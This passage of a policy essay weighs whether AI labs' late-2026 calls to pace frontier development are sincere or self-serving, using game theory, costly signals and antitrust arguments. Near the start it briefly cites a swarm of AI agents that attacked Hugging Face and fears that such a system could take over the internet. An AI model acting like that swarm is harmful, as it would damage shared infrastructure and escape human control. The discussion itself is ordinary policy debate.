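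In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators.

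Altman and Musk responded favourably to the call for a slowdown (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), and Hassabis also backed it. The White House preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord there covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

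On 30 November, Amodei turned from cooperation between companies to legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and government power to block risky training. He also proposed making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic would start with 14 days.

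### The charges against the companies

Sacks responded to the September essay by arguing that if OpenAI and Anthropic think AI is moving too fast, they can slow themselves down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same. Basu reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument that weekend, but also said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution".

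The challenge is fair, because a company that slows down only when its rivals must do so too keeps its competitive position. Amodei even presented this as an advantage, writing that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Sacks also accused Amodei of regulatory capture and told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Slowing down alone would not clear Anthropic of that charge, because a company could sincerely delay a model by six weeks and still profit from audits that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

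Wimbish and Dayen suspect a financial motive. OpenAI and Anthropic were investing enormous sums, and a joint slowdown would let each spend less on training while still selling its existing models. But Anthropic had just made a profit in two consecutive quarters, according to Karpf, so it had less need than most to cut spending. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, "given everything happening with safety". A company short of cash would normally want to sell shares, unless it expected a low price.

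Karpf instead doubts that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, should decide how fast all the companies develop AI, because Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. This objection holds even if Amodei is completely sincere.

Republican congressman Thomas Massie complained about AI companies funding politicians and writing their own rules in reply to Amodei's promise to campaign for AI laws. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, as quoted by Newsweek. His complaint applies at least as well to Leading the Future, which spent its money to prevent strict rules. In Amodei's case, anyone can check the complaint by comparing his essay with the bills Congress eventually considers.

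The people making these charges also have backers. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups amplified the attacks on former employees and others who warned about AI that September.

### Whether one company can slow down alone

The usual reply to Sacks is that a company that slows down alone lets a less careful competitor take the lead. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that if the leading companies paused, their competitors would catch up and take greater risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of the company.

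A game with two companies and invented numbers shows when this reply works. Suppose A and B share a market worth 10 units. If they move at the same speed, they earn 5 each, but if one races while the other slows down, the racer earns 9 and the other 1. Each company's expected loss from a disaster is 1 if both slow down, 4 if one races and 6 if both race. Each company's payoff is its earnings minus its expected loss.

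| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets −3 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (5 instead of 4) or races (−1 instead of −3). B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with −1, although each could have had 4 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

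With these payoffs, the companies are right because a company that followed Sacks's advice would lose 2 units while its rival kept racing, whereas a law that bound both would make both better off. A sincere company would therefore ask for a law, so asking for one is not evidence of bad faith.

The result depends on how dangerous a single racer is. Suppose one reckless company is as dangerous as two, so the expected loss is 6 whenever anybody races. A company that races against one that has slowed down now gets only 9 − 6 = 3, less than the 4 it would get by slowing down too. Each company therefore does best by doing whatever the other does. They could still end up racing out of distrust, but a promise each could verify would be enough to stop them.

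People who believe that AI could kill everyone should see the race this way, since market share would be worthless if everyone died. Embedded evaluators would then matter more than legal compulsion, because they let each company check what the other is doing. It would also be harder for a lab leader to claim to fear extinction while insisting that only a law could make the lab slow down.

The result also depends on how far ahead the leader is. If A is so far ahead that slowing down alone costs it 1 unit of earnings instead of 4, and the expected loss still falls from 6 to 4, it gets 4 − 4 = 0, which is better than the −1 it gets by racing. A short delay costs the leader less than a long one, but it probably also reduces the danger less.

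### When one company's restraint changes what rivals do

The simple game also assumes that A's choice has no effect on B's. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disputes this kind of assumption. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a company stop working to make models more capable, move those staff to safety or products, and resume if the other companies do not follow.

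Suppose that the race lasts ten rounds, though neither company knows this. If both race throughout, A ends with −10. If A slows down in the first round and B joins it for good, A ends with 40. If B keeps racing, A resumes in the second round and ends with −3 − 9 = −12. With p as the chance that B joins, the experiment is worthwhile for A when:

40p − 12(1 − p) > −10, so p > 2/52, or about 4%

A fairly small chance of changing B's mind would therefore justify trying, provided A can catch up as soon as it resumes. If missing the round instead makes A lose another 3 units in each of the nine remaining rounds, a failed attempt leaves A with −39, and p must exceed 29/79, or about 37%, to justify trying. AI that speeds up its own development could make lost ground this hard to recover, which supports Decker.

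More rivals make the experiment riskier. If A had four competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of joining, the chance that all four would join would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Irving also points out that a promise to pause if others do is not necessarily easier to get than a simple pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

A little evidence suggests that restraint can spread. Amodei wrote that the White House accord encouraged steps similar to Anthropic's earlier promise to admit embedded evaluators. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so this is weak evidence about whether rivals would copy a delay.

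People who fear extinction from AI also disagree about whether safety-minded companies should keep building if others won't pause. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander prefers a pause that everyone, including governments, agrees to, and failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If neither is possible, he would have those companies keep building and use their lead for safety work. Vitalik Buterin replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this last plan amounts to racing, whatever the motive. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), thinks that anyone building something that might kill everybody should probably stop. The argument that no company can slow down alone is therefore not only a corporate excuse, but many people who share the companies' stated fears do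 not accept it.

### What the warnings cost the companies

A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up to make it. Economists call an action a costly signal if it is worth taking only for someone who has the quality or belief it is meant to show.

Suppose any AI company would gain $200 million from favourable laws if people believed its warnings. A company that truly fears disaster also values the extra safety from a delay at $300 million. A delay that costs $100 million would be worthwhile for both a cynical company and a frightened one, so accepting it wouldn't show which kind a company is. A delay that costs $400 million would be worthwhile only for the frightened company.

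By this standard the September essay was weak evidence, since it cost Anthropic little beyond the promise to admit evaluators. By December the companies had given up more:

- Anthropic put off pre-training its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest.
- It delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and for a time paused the general release of new ones.
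- It promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models in the first 14 days after training it.
- It agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices.
- OpenAI gave up selling shares to the public in 2026.

The delay to pre-training is probably the biggest sacrifice. It lasts at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also benefited from the delay, because its staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*).

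However, none of the measures stops a lab from training more powerful models indefinitely, and Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also went ahead with its stock market debut, which BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) dates to 19 November. The September essay could have helped to sell those shares if investors took the danger as proof of the technology's power, but the November essay came too late to do so.

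Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the second essay, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, because the price had swung widely since the shares began trading.

The harshest criticism was that the 14-day wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days, while the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

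The short wait is poor evidence of whether a company is sincere. A sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma would probably do a little alone and want a law to require the rest, which would explain the difference between 14 days and 60. A cynical company would do the same if waiting 14 days barely hurt its business.

### Which proposals would bind Anthropic

Amodei's proposed laws are more revealing than his company's voluntary measures, because some would cost Anthropic much more than others.

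| Proposal | Likely cost to Anthropic | Who would probably find it hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Small, since California already requires some | Companies without a safety policy |
| Outside testing and audits | Small compared with its sales | Small developers, unless the law exempts them |
| Embedded evaluators | Small, since it has already agreed to them | Rivals that keep outsiders out |
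| A wait of 60 to 90 days | At least four times its voluntary wait | The companies with the most capable models |
| Power to block risky training | Potentially very large | Companies planning the most ambitious training |
| Freedom for states to go further | Having to follow stricter state laws | All large developers |

Requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators fits Sacks's theory well, because Anthropic already does much of this work and a law would mostly impose new costs on other developers. An exemption for small developers would weaken his case, for the same reason that SB 53's revenue threshold does.

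The power to block training fits his theory badly. No company could be sure that an agency would use the power only against its rivals, and Trump could appoint the agency's head until January 2029. Lotz also reported that Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states may exceed. Most of the industry's election money has instead gone toward a single federal standard that would override state laws.

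The waiting period is harder to classify. It would first restrict the company with the best model, which was often Anthropic. But the wording Häggström quotes only limits using a model to improve future models, so a company could apparently keep selling that model to ordinary customers. If every lab had to wait the same amount of time, the leader might also keep its lead.

Amodei has said that he would accept a global pause too, if others could verify it and China took part. He also thinks such a pause is unlikely, Newsweek reported, so he risks almost nothing by making the offer.

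### Employees who stayed and employees who left

The signatories of the July letter are less independent than a reader might assume from their number. AI companies usually pay their staff partly in shares, so most signatories probably profit when their employer does well. Signing was also fairly safe once a chief scientist and a co-founder had signed. The tools they asked for would slow every company, so any signatory's shares need not lose value relative to a rival's.

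People who resigned usually gave up more. Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Coxon also accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", which the company would be unlikely to script if, as Sacks suggested, someone had orchestrated the resignation.

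Leaving is an imperfect test of sincerity, because former employees may keep some shares and a dramatic resignation can bring fame and a new job. The public also hears much more from people who leave in alarm than from those who leave because they are bored, so resignations can show that particular people are sincere but not how common their fears are.

Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties or shares to promote. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also says company staff are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm, but proving this would require asking both groups the same questions.

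Alexander's evidence about Amodei himself is stronger. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could cooperate on safety instead of racing. He also hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. Amodei therefore cannot have invented his fear, or the idea of cooperating, to help Anthropic in 2026, but he could still favour the version of cooperation that suits his company.

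### The antitrust problem

Competition law discourages the labs from slowing down together, because competitors who agree to hold back can leave customers paying the same price for a worse product. In his September essay, Amodei admitted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Wimbish and Dayen also describe the plan as a cartel. They cite signs that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already setting up a body to write standards for themselves. Such a body could make the companies safer, but they could also use it to agree on matters unrelated to safety, such as how often to release new products.

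Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so the labs have a good reason not to agree privately on a slower pace. That does not excuse a lab from slowing down alone, because a company can delay its own model without anyone's agreement, as Anthropic did.

Government support could include a broad exemption from antitrust law, but this might also protect agreements that do nothing for safety. Regulators could instead tell companies which kinds of cooperation are legal, without protecting a whole class of agreements from lawsuits.

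The legislation Amodei proposed in November would avoid much of the problem. If Congress required a waiting period, companies could comply without agreeing on anything with their competitors. The cartel charge is therefore stronger against the September plan than against the November one.

### What would separate sincerity from strategy in 2027

The first evidence should come in January, when Anthropic decides whether to begin pre-training. Amodei promised to extend the delay if the safety and security work was not good enough. Starting on time would be consistent with either sincere concern or self-interest, but evaluators with access to the company could report whether it had met its own conditions. A second delay while a rival was pulling ahead would be persuasive evidence of sincere concern, because Anthropic would be acting against its commercial interest.

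The 14-day wait will provide a similar test. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen it. If the company does that while it is behind its rivals, the cynical explanation becomes much less plausible. If it drops the wait as soon as OpenAI or Google releases a better model, the promise probably meant little. If a rival adopts its own wait, that would suggest one company's restraint can change what others do.

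The companies' lobbying over an actual bill will probably be the best evidence of their motives. If Anthropic supports audits but asks legislators to weaken the waiting period and the power to block training, Sacks will have a good case that it is seeking regulatory capture. If it backs a bill that keeps both provisions and exempts small developers, even after OpenAI and Google object, regulatory capture will be a poor explanation of its position.

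Company accounts can provide evidence of whether the slowdown is about money. If Wimbish and Dayen are right that it is, spending on training should fall and the savings should go to shareholders or towards reducing losses, whereas sincere labs should put more of the money into security and safety research. Anthropic must now publish regular accounts, though these may not separate safety from other research. Altman gave safety as the reason for postponing OpenAI's share sale, so selling shares in 2027 without any improvement in safety would suggest that he had other reasons.
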